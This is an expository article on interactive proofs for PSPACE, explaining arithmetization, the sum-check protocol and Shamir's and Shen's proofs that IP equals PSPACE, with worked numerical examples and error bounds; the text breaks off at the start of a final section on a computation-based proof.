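# Interactive proofs for PSPACE and the work they demand of an honest prover

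## What an interactive proof is and what PSPACE contains

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true by answering questions about it. The verifier is fast and tosses coins to choose its questions. The prover may have far more computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. In 1989 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. In the classical protocols, however, the prover's work can be enormous even when the prover is honest and the claim is true.

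### Proofs on paper

Complexity theorists call a procedure fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. A written proof is useful only if the reader can check it fast. In the lecture slides *Interactive Proofs*, Umans therefore defines proofs so that true assertions have them, false ones do not, and checking takes polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this sort, called certificates. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every set of 300, but checking a proposed list takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

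"No" answers can be harder to certify, as Babai illustrates with a fable in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). King Arthur asks Merlin to marry off 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple likes each other. Merlin sees that no such matching exists, but Arthur will not go through all the possible pairings. A theorem of Dénes Kőnig guarantees a short reason for the failure, in this case 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies, and Arthur can check that. Arthur then asks Merlin to seat the knights at a round table so that no neighbours fight. This is also impossible, but no one knows of a short reason that exists in every such case. Claims that nothing in a huge set of candidates works make up the class coNP, and most theorists expect that many of them have no short certificates.

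### Questions and coin tosses

The modern definition comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They compared NP to proofs that can be written down in a book and their own notion to proofs that can be explained in class, where a lecturer only has to answer the questions students ask rather than every possible question in advance, as one must in a book.

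Conversation adds power only when the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question beforehand and write down the whole dialogue, and the written dialogue is then an ordinary certificate.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated this with squares in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder on division by a fixed number m counts. If m = 15 and we ignore numbers that share a factor with it, the only squares are 1 and 4. For example, 7² = 49 leaves remainder 4. For large m with unknown factors, they knew of no fast way to tell squares from non-squares. Suppose the prover claims that 2 is not a square modulo 15. The verifier picks a random z and secretly tosses a coin. It sends z² on heads or 2z² on tails, and asks the prover which way the coin fell. Heads always produces 1 or 4 and tails produces 2 or 8, so a prover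 that can recognize squares answers correctly every time.

Now suppose the prover makes the same claim about 4, which is a square. The message is equally likely to be 1 or 4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess the result of the toss. The chance of guessing correctly in all of forty rounds is about one in a trillion.

This claim also has a written certificate, the factorization of m, so the example shows the technique but not that interaction goes beyond NP. As evidence that it does, Babai and Moran (1988) pointed to a protocol by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson for proving that two networks are different under any relabelling of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. At the time, no one knew of a short certificate for such claims.

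Babai arrived at interactive proofs independently while looking for the smallest extension of NP that would cover certain problems about groups of matrices. In his version, the Arthur–Merlin game, the prover sees all the verifier's coin tosses. That would break the protocol for squares, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that the two versions can prove exactly the same claims. This is convenient because a verifier with no secrets only has to send random numbers and check the replies at the end.

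### Completeness, soundness and the prover's time

In Babai's formulation, the verifier runs in polynomial time and exchanges polynomially many messages with the prover before it accepts or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, the honest prover, meaning the strategy that the protocol prescribes, makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
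- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3, whatever its strategy.

The exact values 2/3 and 1/3 matter little, because repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote shrinks the error. A thousand runs reduce an error of one third to less than one in 10²⁴. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) set a stricter standard and remarked on this use of repetition in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of the 1985 paper. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs.

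Soundness must hold against every possible cheater, including one with unlimited computing power, so the verifier needs to trust only its own coins. Completeness concerns a single honest strategy, and the definition puts no limit on how long that strategy takes to run. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the length of the prover's computation does not matter, provided that the verifier's part is easy, though they also defined a separate class for protocols whose prover runs within a given time T(n). Soundness against an all-powerful prover does not imply that the honest prover must be all-powerful. In the protocol for squares, an honest prover that knows the factors of m can answer quickly without weakening the guarantee against cheaters.

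An *argument* is a protocol with a weaker soundness guarantee, which holds only against computationally limited provers, usually because cheating would require breaking a cryptographic code.

### PSPACE and quantified formulas

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation takes. The class is very large because a computer can reuse memory but not time. It contains all of NP, since a machine can try every possible certificate in turn, erasing each one before writing the next. The running time is still limited, because a machine with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ possible states and must stop within roughly that many steps or loop forever.

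The standard example of a hard problem in PSPACE uses Boolean formulas, expressions that combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". In a quantified Boolean formula, every variable comes with "for all" or "there exists" in front:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … φ(x₁, …, xₙ)

TQBF ("true quantified Boolean formula") is the problem of deciding whether a given quantified Boolean formula is true. The quantifiers may come in any order, but Tang notes in *Shamir's proof of PSPACE ⊆ IP from sumcheck* that inserting dummy variables makes them alternate strictly.

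Such a formula describes a game in which two players set the variables from left to right. The "exists" player sets the ∃ variables and wants φ to come out true, while the "for all" player sets the ∀ variables and wants it false. The formula is true exactly when the "exists" player has a winning strategy. The order of moves matters. "For every x there is a y that differs from x" is true because the "exists" player moves second and can pick the opposite value. "There is a y that differs from every x" is false because the "exists" player has to choose y first. Nested statements of this kind, in which every move must have a reply, are called *alternating claims*. Deciding who wins suitably generalized board games, including a version of Go, has the same structure and is as hard as TQBF.

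Solving TQBF takes little memory. A program walks through the tree of all possible plays one branch at a time, and at each level it stores the current move and the result of the branch already finished. With 60 variables there are 2⁶⁰ complete plays, about 10¹⁸, but the program tracks only 60 levels.

Every other problem in PSPACE translates quickly into a quantified formula, so TQBF is called *PSPACE-complete*. The translation repeatedly splits a computation at its midpoint. A machine can get from memory state A to memory state B in 2ᵏ steps exactly when there is a midpoint M such that, for each of the two halves, A to M and M to B, it can make the journey in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. Applying this k times turns an exponentially long computation into a formula of polynomial length, with k alternations between "there is" and "for each".

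Bun's lecture notes *IP = PSPACE* describe a tree of every conversation that a given verifier could have. The value of a point in the tree is the highest value among its branches if the prover speaks there, and their average if the verifier tosses coins. The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. Walking the tree one branch at a time computes this value in polynomial memory, so every problem in IP lies in PSPACE. A quantified formula gives nearly the same tree, with a hostile opponent in place of the coins. Shamir proved the harder direction, that a verifier with only coins can check who wins against this opponent.

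### Why a certificate is probably out of reach

The obvious certificate for a true quantified formula is a winning strategy for the "exists" player. If 60 variables alternate, the opponent makes 30 binary choices, so a strategy written out in full has to cover 2³⁰ lines of play, more than a billion. Some strategies have a short description, such as "always pick the opposite value", but the verifier would still have to check that the rule wins in every line, and that claim may itself have no short proof. The natural certificate for a false formula is a winning strategy for the "for all" player, which is just as long.

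This is expected but unproved. If true quantified formulas had short certificates, so would every claim in PSPACE, including Merlin's claim that no peaceful seating exists. A proof that some claims in coNP lack short certificates would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable certificates also has a fast solution. On 3 December 2026, Computational Complexity, a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, described that question as open and unlikely to be resolved by AI soon.

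Claims about hardness call for caution, because a well-known conjecture was recently refuted. Theorists had long supposed that deciding whether a Boolean formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm from October 2026 that takes slightly less time. Its running time still exceeds every polynomial, and finding certificates faster does not create them where none exist.

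Before December 1989, the evidence suggested that a conversation could not replace the missing certificate. Babai and Moran reported a result of Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos that if a fixed number of messages were enough for every claim in coNP, then problems with any fixed number of alternations would reduce to problems with two, which few theorists believe. This result does not rule out a conversation whose length grows with the input, but Fortnow and Sipser found a further obstacle. They constructed an *oracle*, a source of answers that a computation can query but not inspect, relative to which some claims in coNP have no interactive proof of any polynomial length. Babai recalled thinking it plausible that interactive proofs could not cover coNP.

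By the dates in Bun's notes, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan then announced an interactive proof for counting problems on 13 December, and Shamir's theorem followed on 26 December. Neither result contradicts the oracle construction. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the proof that IP equals PSPACE does not relativize, so it can fail once all parties have access to the same oracle. The new protocols have to inspect the formula to rewrite it as a polynomial, and an oracle's inner workings cannot be inspected.

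### Why polynomials expose lies

The protocols do their arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder on division by p after each addition or multiplication. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 3 = 1. Because p is prime, every number except 0 has a reciprocal (modulo 7, the reciprocal of 5 is 3), so division works as usual. The numbers 0 to p − 1 with this arithmetic form a *finite field* F of size |F| = p.

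All the protocols rely on the fact that, over such a field, two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree on at most d points. Their difference h(t) is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and they agree at r exactly when h(r) = 0. Each such r allows us to divide h by (t − r), which lowers the degree by one, so there are at most d such points. This bound requires the modulus to be prime. Modulo 8, for example, the polynomial t² − 1 has degree 2 but four zeros, at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

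A random point of F therefore distinguishes two such polynomials except with probability at most d/|F|. Modulo 101, t² and 3t − 2 agree only at t = 1 and t = 2, so a random point fails to distinguish them about 2% of the time. With degree 300 and a prime near 2¹⁰⁰, the probability of failure is at most about 2 in 10²⁸. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to polynomials in several variables, where d is the total degree.

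Suppose the prover has to state a polynomial and states a false one. The verifier picks a random r and evaluates the stated polynomial there, which takes little computation. The result is almost certainly wrong. The verifier may be unable to compute the correct value itself, but the prover now has to defend a false statement about a single number, at a point it did not choose.

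## How the sum-check protocol proves a count

The sum-check protocol grew out of the work of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in December 1989. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a polynomial's values, over all inputs made of 0s and 1s, add up to a stated total. With n variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, too many for the verifier to add up. Instead, the verifier asks about one variable at a time and picks a random point after each answer. A false total then leads to one false statement after another, until the verifier can check the last one itself. When the polynomial represents a Boolean formula, the total is the number of ways to make the formula true.

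### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Let 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". *Arithmetization* replaces each logical operation by arithmetic that gives the same result on these two numbers:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.
- x AND y becomes xy, which equals 1 only if both are 1.
- x OR y becomes x + y − xy. Without the last term, the result would be 2 when both are 1.

Take the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃). The first bracket becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The second becomes (1 − x₂) + x₃ − (1 − x₂)x₃, which simplifies to 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃. The AND multiplies them:

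P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃)

Four of the eight assignments make the formula true: (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). P equals 1 on these and 0 on the other four, so its values add up to 4.

We can also evaluate P at other numbers, such as P(5, 7, 2) = (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 7 + 14) = −184, which is 18 modulo 101. "5 OR 7" has no logical meaning, but anyone who has the formula can compute P at this point, and the verifier will use points like it to catch a cheating prover.

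The verifier substitutes numbers into the formula and works through it one operation at a time, which is fast. It never multiplies out the brackets, since that could produce exponentially many terms. Rao (2024) warns in *Lecture 18* that the way OR is written also matters. The expression x + y − xy contains x and y twice each, so a chain of 30 nested ORs would contain its innermost variable about a billion times. The expression 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) is the same polynomial but contains x and y only once each.

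The degree of P stays low because NOT leaves the degree unchanged, while AND and OR at most add the degrees of their two parts. It is therefore at most the number of places where variables occur in the formula. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, consider formulas that join m clauses with AND, where each clause is an OR of three variables or negated variables. These formulas' polynomials have degree at most 3m.

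All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which must be larger than 2ⁿ because otherwise different counts can be equal modulo p. Modulo 2, for example, the count of four satisfying assignments above is the same as a count of zero. In Arora and Barak's version, the prover sends a prime between 2ⁿ and 2²ⁿ, and the verifier checks that it is prime. The verifier must also reject any claimed count above 2ⁿ, since modulo 101 a claim of 105 is the same as a claim of 4.

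Sum-check must sometimes work with a small prime. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) needs a fixed prime, which may divide the number of satisfying assignments and so make the count zero modulo that prime. The paper therefore introduces a new variable for each original one and multiplies each assignment's contribution by the new variables for those it sets to true. Different assignments then contribute different terms, which cannot cancel, and the verifier tests the resulting polynomial at a random point.

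### One variable at a time

Suppose the prover claims that P adds up to K over all 0/1 inputs. Let d be the highest power to which any single variable occurs in P. The protocol has one round per variable:

1. The prover leaves x₁ open, sums over all 0/1 values of the other variables, and sends the coefficients of the result, s₁(X) = Σ P(X, x₂, …, xₙ).
2. The verifier checks that the degree of s₁ is at most d and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = K. The second check works because every assignment has either x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1.
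3. The verifier draws a random number r₁ from the field, sends it to the prover, and computes s₁(r₁).
4. The prover now has to show that P(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) adds up to s₁(r₁) over the remaining variables. This is a claim of the original kind with one variable fewer, so both parties repeat the steps with x₂, then x₃, and so on.

After n rounds every variable has a random value, so there is nothing left to sum. The prover's last claim is that P(r₁, …, rₙ) equals a certain number, and the verifier checks this by evaluating P at that point.

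In the example, the prover claims K = 4 and both parties work modulo 101. With x₁ left as a variable X, the four settings of (x₂, x₃) contribute X each for (0,0) and (0,1), 0 for (1,0) and 1 for (1,1). The prover's first message is their sum, 2X + 1. Suppose the verifier draws 5, 7 and 2.

| Round | Honest message | Value at 0 plus value at 1 | Random point | New value to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
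| 1 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4X² − 13X + 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 7 | 115 = 14 |
| 3 | 41X + 37 | 37 + 78 = 115 = 14 | 2 | 119 = 18 |

The second message is P(5, X, 0) + P(5, X, 1), or (5 − 4X)(2 − X). The third is P(5, 7, X) = −23(7X − 6), which reduces to 41X + 37 modulo 101. At X = 2 this gives 18, which matches the verifier's own calculation of P(5, 7, 2) above, so the verifier accepts.

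The verifier checks the sum without adding up its eight terms. This saves no work with three variables, but with 300 variables the sum has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 300 rounds and one evaluation of P.

### Why a false count gets caught

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the formula has 5 satisfying assignments. It cannot send the true polynomial, 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It could send 3X + 1 instead, since 1 + 4 = 5. The difference between the two polynomials is X, which is zero only at X = 0. The prover therefore escapes in this round only if the verifier draws 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Both polynomials equal 1 at that point, so the prover can answer honestly from then on.

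If the verifier draws 5 instead, the cheat must defend 16, but the true value is 11. It might send 4X² − 8X + 10, which passes the next check because 10 + 6 = 16. This polynomial equals 49 at the random point 7, where the true value is 14. The cheat then sends 76X + 37, which also passes because 37 + 113 = 150 = 49. This equals 88 at the random point 2, but the verifier computes P(5, 7, 2) = 18 and rejects at the final check.

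The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose the prover starts some round with a false value to defend. The honest polynomial s for that round adds up to the true value, so it fails the check, and the prover has to send a different polynomial t. Both have degree at most d, so the chance that they agree at the random point r is at most d/|F|. If they disagree at r, the prover enters the next round with another false value to defend.

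The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Over n rounds, the cheat therefore gets a lucky draw with probability at most nd/|F|. Without one, its last claim about P(r₁, …, rₙ) is false, and the verifier finds this out by evaluating P. So

the probability that the verifier accepts a false count is at most nd/|F|.

The bound on the verifier's chance of accepting a false count holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, because the argument uses only the number of points at which two different polynomials can agree. When the count is true, the honest prover passes every check, so the verifier always accepts.

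Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a slightly tighter bound by replacing nd with the sum of the degrees in the separate variables. In the example, x₂ occurs squared and the other two variables only to the first power, so the bound is 4/101, compared with 6/101 from nd/|F|. The tighter bound is nearly exact, since a cheating prover that picks the best possible message in every round succeeds with probability 1 − (100 × 99 × 100)/101³, or about 3.9%, and 4/101 is about 3.96%.

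A realistic prime makes the risk of accepting a false count negligible. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals each, the degrees in the separate variables add up to at most 3,000. With a prime between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁶⁰⁰, a cheating prover therefore succeeds with probability below 10⁻⁸⁶. The prover sends at most 3,300 coefficients, about a quarter of a megabyte in total.

### Rules the verifier cannot skip

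The protocol is worthless without the degree check. Modulo 101, X¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every X except 0, by Fermat's little theorem. A cheating prover could then claim a count of 5 by sending 2X + 2 − X¹⁰⁰. It equals 2 at X = 0 and agrees with the honest 2X + 1 everywhere else, so its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2 + 3 = 5. The prover would escape detection with probability 100/101 instead of 1/101.

The prover must also commit to its polynomial before it learns the random point. If a cheating prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 58X + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 82, which add up to 106 = 5, and the value at 5 is 314 = 11, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from there, and the verifier would accept.

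Many practical systems avoid the back-and-forth by computing the "random" points from the prover's messages with a hash function, whose output is hard to predict. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, mention a published description of this method that left some values out of the hash, which made several implementations vulnerable. They cite such errors as a reason to have computers check security proofs.

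Their own paper contains such a proof for sum-check, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. As far as they knew, it was the first machine-checked security proof of an interactive proof in which the number of rounds grows with the input. They first proved the result for any structure satisfying a short list of rules and then showed that polynomials satisfy them, so proofs for variants of the protocol can reuse most of the work. Others have since studied systems built on sum-check. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers a protocol that applies sum-check to a circuit layer by layer.

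### Proving that no assignment works

To prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover claims a count of 0 and runs the protocol. It still has to send polynomials that may be nonzero, because an unsatisfiable formula's polynomial is 0 on every 0/1 input but can be nonzero elsewhere. For example, the formula "x AND NOT x" becomes x(1 − x), which is 0 at both 0 and 1 but −20 at 5.

Every problem in coNP translates quickly into the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable, so all of coNP has interactive proofs. However, sum-check does not supply the missing certificates, because a written record of a successful conversation proves nothing to a third party. A cheating prover that picks the "random" points itself can easily produce a convincing record for a false claim, as the message 58X + 24 shows. The verifier has good reason to believe the claim only because it drew each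 point itself after receiving the prover's message.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues first proved the result with matrices instead of formulas, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). If a matrix of 0s and 1s records which of N knights and N ladies like each other, its *permanent* is the number of ways to marry them all off so that each couple like each other. Leslie Valiant had shown that computing permanents is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

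In this protocol, the prover states the permanent of an N × N matrix. A standard formula expresses it in terms of the permanents of N smaller matrices, which the prover also states. To avoid checking N separate claims, the verifier merges them two at a time. Given claims about matrices C and D, it asks for the permanent of C + X(D − C) as a polynomial in X and checks that this polynomial gives the claimed values at X = 0 and X = 1. The verifier then picks a random X and keeps only the claim about the resulting matrix. If the claim about C or D was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too. Fewer than N² expanding and merging steps reduce the original claim to one about a single number, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability below N³/p.

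The idea came from research on testing programs. Richard Lipton had noticed that a program that computes permanents correctly for most matrices can be made reliable for all of them. To find the permanent of A, one picks a random matrix B, runs the program on A + B, A + 2B, A + 3B and so on, fits a polynomial through the answers, and uses it to calculate the value at A. By László Babai's account, this led Nisan to a protocol with several provers, which he announced by e-mail on 27 November 1989. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough, and on 11 December the group in Chicago found that it was. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then showed how to count satisfying assignments directly, and this later version is the sum-check protocol for formulas.

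In Babai's fable, the protocol for permanents finally lets Merlin prove to Arthur that the knights have no peaceful seating. Merlin sends him a matrix with 103,680,300 rows, whose permanent is the number of peaceful seatings multiplied by a power of 2. He then offers to prove that this permanent is zero, with an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Lund and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to prove something that a published oracle construction had seemed to rule out. Their protocol also seemed to be the first to need a number of rounds that grows with the input. A version with a fixed number of rounds is unlikely to exist, by the result of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos.

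The honest prover has to do all this work, counting satisfying assignments even when the claim is only that there are none. Counting also lets it prove more than unsatisfiability. Seinosuke Toda had recently shown that a fast algorithm with access to exact counts can decide any claim with a fixed number of alternations, such as "there is a move such that for every reply there is a winning answer", so these claims have interactive proofs too. In TQBF the number of alternations grows with the formula, and no one knows how to decide those claims by counting.

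## How Shamir's theorem handles alternating quantifiers

The sum-check protocol proves how many assignments satisfy a formula, but this number does not determine whether a quantified formula is true. For example, "for every x there is a y that differs from x" is true and "there is a y that differs from every x" is false, although the same two assignments satisfy "x and y differ" in both cases. Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* keeps sum-check's method of removing one variable at a time and moving to a random point after each answer. It adds an arithmetic for the quantifiers and a way to keep the prover's messages short.

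### Quantifiers as arithmetic

Let p be a polynomial that takes only the values 0 and 1 at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, uses these rules:

- "For all x" becomes p(0)p(1), which is 1 only if both values are 1.
- "There is x" becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)), which is 1 if at least one value is 1.

If p contains other variables, the result is a polynomial in those variables. Applying the rules from the innermost quantifier outwards turns the whole formula into a single number, 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

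"x and y differ" can be written as (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y). The first bracket becomes x + y − xy and the second simplifies to 1 − xy, so

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy)

The two orders of quantifiers then give the following results:

| Step | For all x there is y | There is y for all x |
|---|---|---|
| Set the inner variable to 0 and to 1 | x and 1 − x | y and 1 − y |
| Apply the inner quantifier | 1 − x + x² | y − y² |
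| Set the outer variable to 0 and to 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Apply the outer quantifier | 1 | 0 |

The order of the quantifiers matters here because of the inner one. In both columns, the inner quantifier combines a 0 and a 1. "There is" gives 1 because it requires only one value to be 1, while "for all" gives 0 because it requires both. The outer quantifier then combines two equal values, so swapping it for the other quantifier would not change the result in this example.

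### Why the messages become too long

Each quantifier multiplies two copies of the polynomial, one for each value of its variable, so the degree in every remaining variable can double. For example, if the two copies are x and 1 − x, which have degree 1, the inner quantifier combines them into a polynomial of degree 2.

An extreme case is the formula x₁ with 59 more quantifiers after the one for x₁, all over variables that never occur in the formula. Each "for all" squares the polynomial, and each "there is" turns p into 2p − p². Starting from X, alternating quantifiers give X², then 2X² − X⁴, then the square of that. Each quantifier doubles the degree, so after all 59 it is 2⁵⁹, about 6 × 10¹⁷, and the prover would have to send this polynomial in the first round.

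The verifier cannot read a polynomial of this degree in polynomial time, as Katz points out, so the protocol would fail even for an honest prover with a true claim. A prime with 200 digits would still make it very unlikely that a false polynomial of this degree agrees with the true one at a random point. Counting does not require messages this long, because adding two polynomials never raises the degree.

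### Shamir's repair

Shamir used a plain sum, p(0) + p(1), for "there is", so that only "for all" could double the degree. The remaining task was to rewrite the formula so that this happens to each variable at most once. In a *simple* formula, at most one "for all" stands between a variable's quantifier and any place where the variable occurs. A worksheet from *Foundations and Frontiers of Probabilistic Proofs* (2023) contains this formula, which is not simple:

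∃x₁ ∀x₂ ((x₁ OR x₂) AND ∀x₃ (x₁ OR x₃))

Both ∀x₂ and ∀x₃ stand between ∃x₁ and the last x₁. Shamir's method introduces a copy of x₁ immediately after ∀x₂:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₁′ ((x₁ equals x₁′) AND (x₁′ OR x₂) AND ∀x₃ (x₁′ OR x₃))

The copy has the same truth value as the original, but only one "for all" now separates the copy's quantifier from its last occurrence. That quantifier is a "there is", which adds a sum and doesn't double the degree again. Johannes Mittmann's account of the proof, also titled *IP = PSPACE*, shows that on the order of n² such steps make any formula of length n simple. The polynomial in each message then has degree at most twice the length of the simple formula.

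When "there is" is turned into a sum, a true formula can have any positive value, including an enormous one. Mittmann's example is "for all x₁, …, x₆₀ there is x₆₁ such that x₆₁ or not x₆₁". The inner sum equals 2, and each of the 60 "for all" quantifiers squares the value. The final value has more than 10¹⁸ binary digits.

The prover can state the formula's value only modulo a prime, and the prime must not divide that value, since a true formula would then appear to have the value 0. For a formula of length n, a suitable prime always exists between 2ⁿ and 2³ⁿ. This range contains more than 2ⁿ primes, and their product exceeds the formula's largest possible value, so they cannot all divide the value of a true formula.

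### Shen's linearization

Alexander Shen published a simpler repair in 1992, on the three journal pages after Shamir's paper. It relies on the fact that quantifiers use a polynomial's values only at 0 and 1, so we are free to change the polynomial everywhere else. *Linearization* in x replaces p by

(1 − x)p(0) + x·p(1)

The linearized polynomial has the same values as p at 0 and 1, but its degree in x is at most 1. Since raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, linearization simply replaces every power of x with x. The inner polynomial 1 − x + x² becomes 1 − x + x = 1. With the quantifiers in the other order, y − y² becomes y − y = 0.

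In Katz's version of the protocol, linearization of every remaining variable takes place before each quantifier can double the degrees again. With Lᵢ for linearization in xᵢ, a formula that starts with "for all" becomes

∀x₁ L₁ ∃x₂ L₁L₂ ∀x₃ L₁L₂L₃ … P

The operators act on P from right to left. The protocol removes them from left to right, one per round. At the start of a round, the prover has to defend some value v. It sends a polynomial s(X) that should describe everything to the right of the current operator, with X in place of the operator's variable and random numbers in place of the others. The verifier's check depends on the operator:

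| Operator | Check |
|---|---|
| For all x | s(0)s(1) = v |
| There is x | 1 − (1 − s(0))(1 − s(1)) = v |
| Linearize x, where x currently has the value a | (1 − a)s(0) + a·s(1) = v |

If the check succeeds, the verifier sets x to a random number r, and the prover has to prove in the next round that s(r) is the correct value. Linearization needs its own rounds because the verifier never has the intermediate polynomials, only a claimed value at one point, which is not enough to work out the linearized polynomial.

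### A complete run

When the quantifiers are "for all x there is y", the operators are ∀x, linearize x, ∃y, linearize x, linearize y. The prover claims the value 1. Both parties work modulo 101, so −19 is the same as 82.

| Operator | Honest message | Check | New point | Value to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | x = 5 | 1 |
| Linearize x | 1 − X + X² | (−4) × 1 + 5 × 1 = 1 | x = 7 | 43 |
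| ∃y | 7 − 13X | 1 − (−6) × 7 = 43 | y = 2 | −19 |
| Linearize x | 2 − 3X | (−6) × 2 + 7 × (−1) = −19 | x = 3 | −7 |
| Linearize y | 3 − 11X + 6X² | (−1) × 3 + 2 × (−2) = −7 | y = 4 | 55 |

No operators remain, so the verifier evaluates the original polynomial. P(3, 4) is (3 + 4 − 12)(1 − 12) = 55, and the verifier accepts.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that "there is y for all x" has value 1. The honest first message would be the constant 0, which fails the check. The prover can instead send X, which amounts to claiming that y = 1 differs from every x. This passes the check because 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1. If the verifier draws y = 5, the prover must then defend the value 5, although the true value is 0.

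The next operator linearizes y. The honest message is X − X², but the cheat needs a polynomial that gives 5, such as 2X − X². If the verifier then draws y = 7, the cheat has to defend −35 where the true value is −42. In the round for "for all x", the values of the honest message 7 − 13X at 0 and 1 multiply to 7 × (−6) = −42. The cheat needs −35, so it has to replace this message too, for example with 7 − 12X. Each of these false polynomials agrees with the honest one only at X = 0.

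The verifier must draw a new point in a linearization round, even though the variable already has a value. If the verifier kept y = 5 in the second round, a cheating prover could send 24X² − 23X, which passes the check because it is 0 at X = 0 and 1 at X = 1. At X = 5 this polynomial equals 81, which is also the true value of y − y², so the prover could answer honestly from then on. Saha and Srivastava (2014) go through this round in detail in *Computational Complexity Theory*. The cheating prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the check, and a point drawn afterwards will probably expose it.

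### Rounds and error

A formula with n variables has n quantifiers and needs 1 + 2 + … + n linearizations, so the protocol takes n(n + 3)/2 rounds. An honest prover with a true claim passes every check. As in sum-check, a prover defending a false value has a probability of at most d/|F| of ending any one round with a true value to defend, where d is the largest degree the verifier allows in that round.

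The allowed degree is 1 in each of the n quantifier rounds, because the polynomial to the operator's right is already linear in that variable. It is 2 in most linearization rounds, since one quantifier can at most double a degree of 1. The exceptions are the last n rounds, which deal with the formula's own polynomial. For m clauses of three literals each, its degree is at most 3m. Adding up n × 1, n(n − 1)/2 × 2 and n × 3m gives Katz's bound:

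the probability that the verifier accepts a false formula is at most (3mn + n²)/|F|.

For 60 variables and 200 clauses, the protocol takes 1,890 rounds. With a prime near 2¹⁰⁰, the prover sends about half a megabyte, and the verifier accepts a false formula with probability about 3 in 10²⁶. The prime does not have to exceed 2ⁿ, as it does in the counting protocol, because the formula's value can only be 0 or 1.

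*Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026) uses a variant that also lowers the degree of the formula's own polynomial. The variant continues the game between the two players into the formula. The "for all" player chooses which of the two parts to examine at each AND, and the "exists" player does so at each OR, until they reach a single variable or its negation. A new quantified variable z records each choice. If A and B are the polynomials for the two parts and have degree 1 in every variable, then so does the combined polynomial (1 − z)A + zB.

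Every message is then a polynomial of degree at most 2, so the field can be small. For 100 variables, including the new ones, a field with 65,536 elements keeps the error below 1/4, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

Because TQBF is PSPACE-complete, this gives every problem in PSPACE an interactive proof. The prover can also show that a formula is false by claiming the value 0 and running the same protocol. The verifier needs the formula itself for its final step, and the theorem fails relative to some oracles, as Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*.

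### A proof that starts from the computation

Rutgers University's *Complexity of Computation* (2007) contains another proof, which needs neither quantified formulas nor linearization. Let Rₖ(A, B) be 1 if the machine gets from memory state A to memory state B in exactly 2ᵏ steps, and 0 otherwise. Splitting the journey at its midpoint M gives

Rₖ₊₁(A, B) = Σ Rₖ(A, M)·Rₖ(M, B), summed over all M

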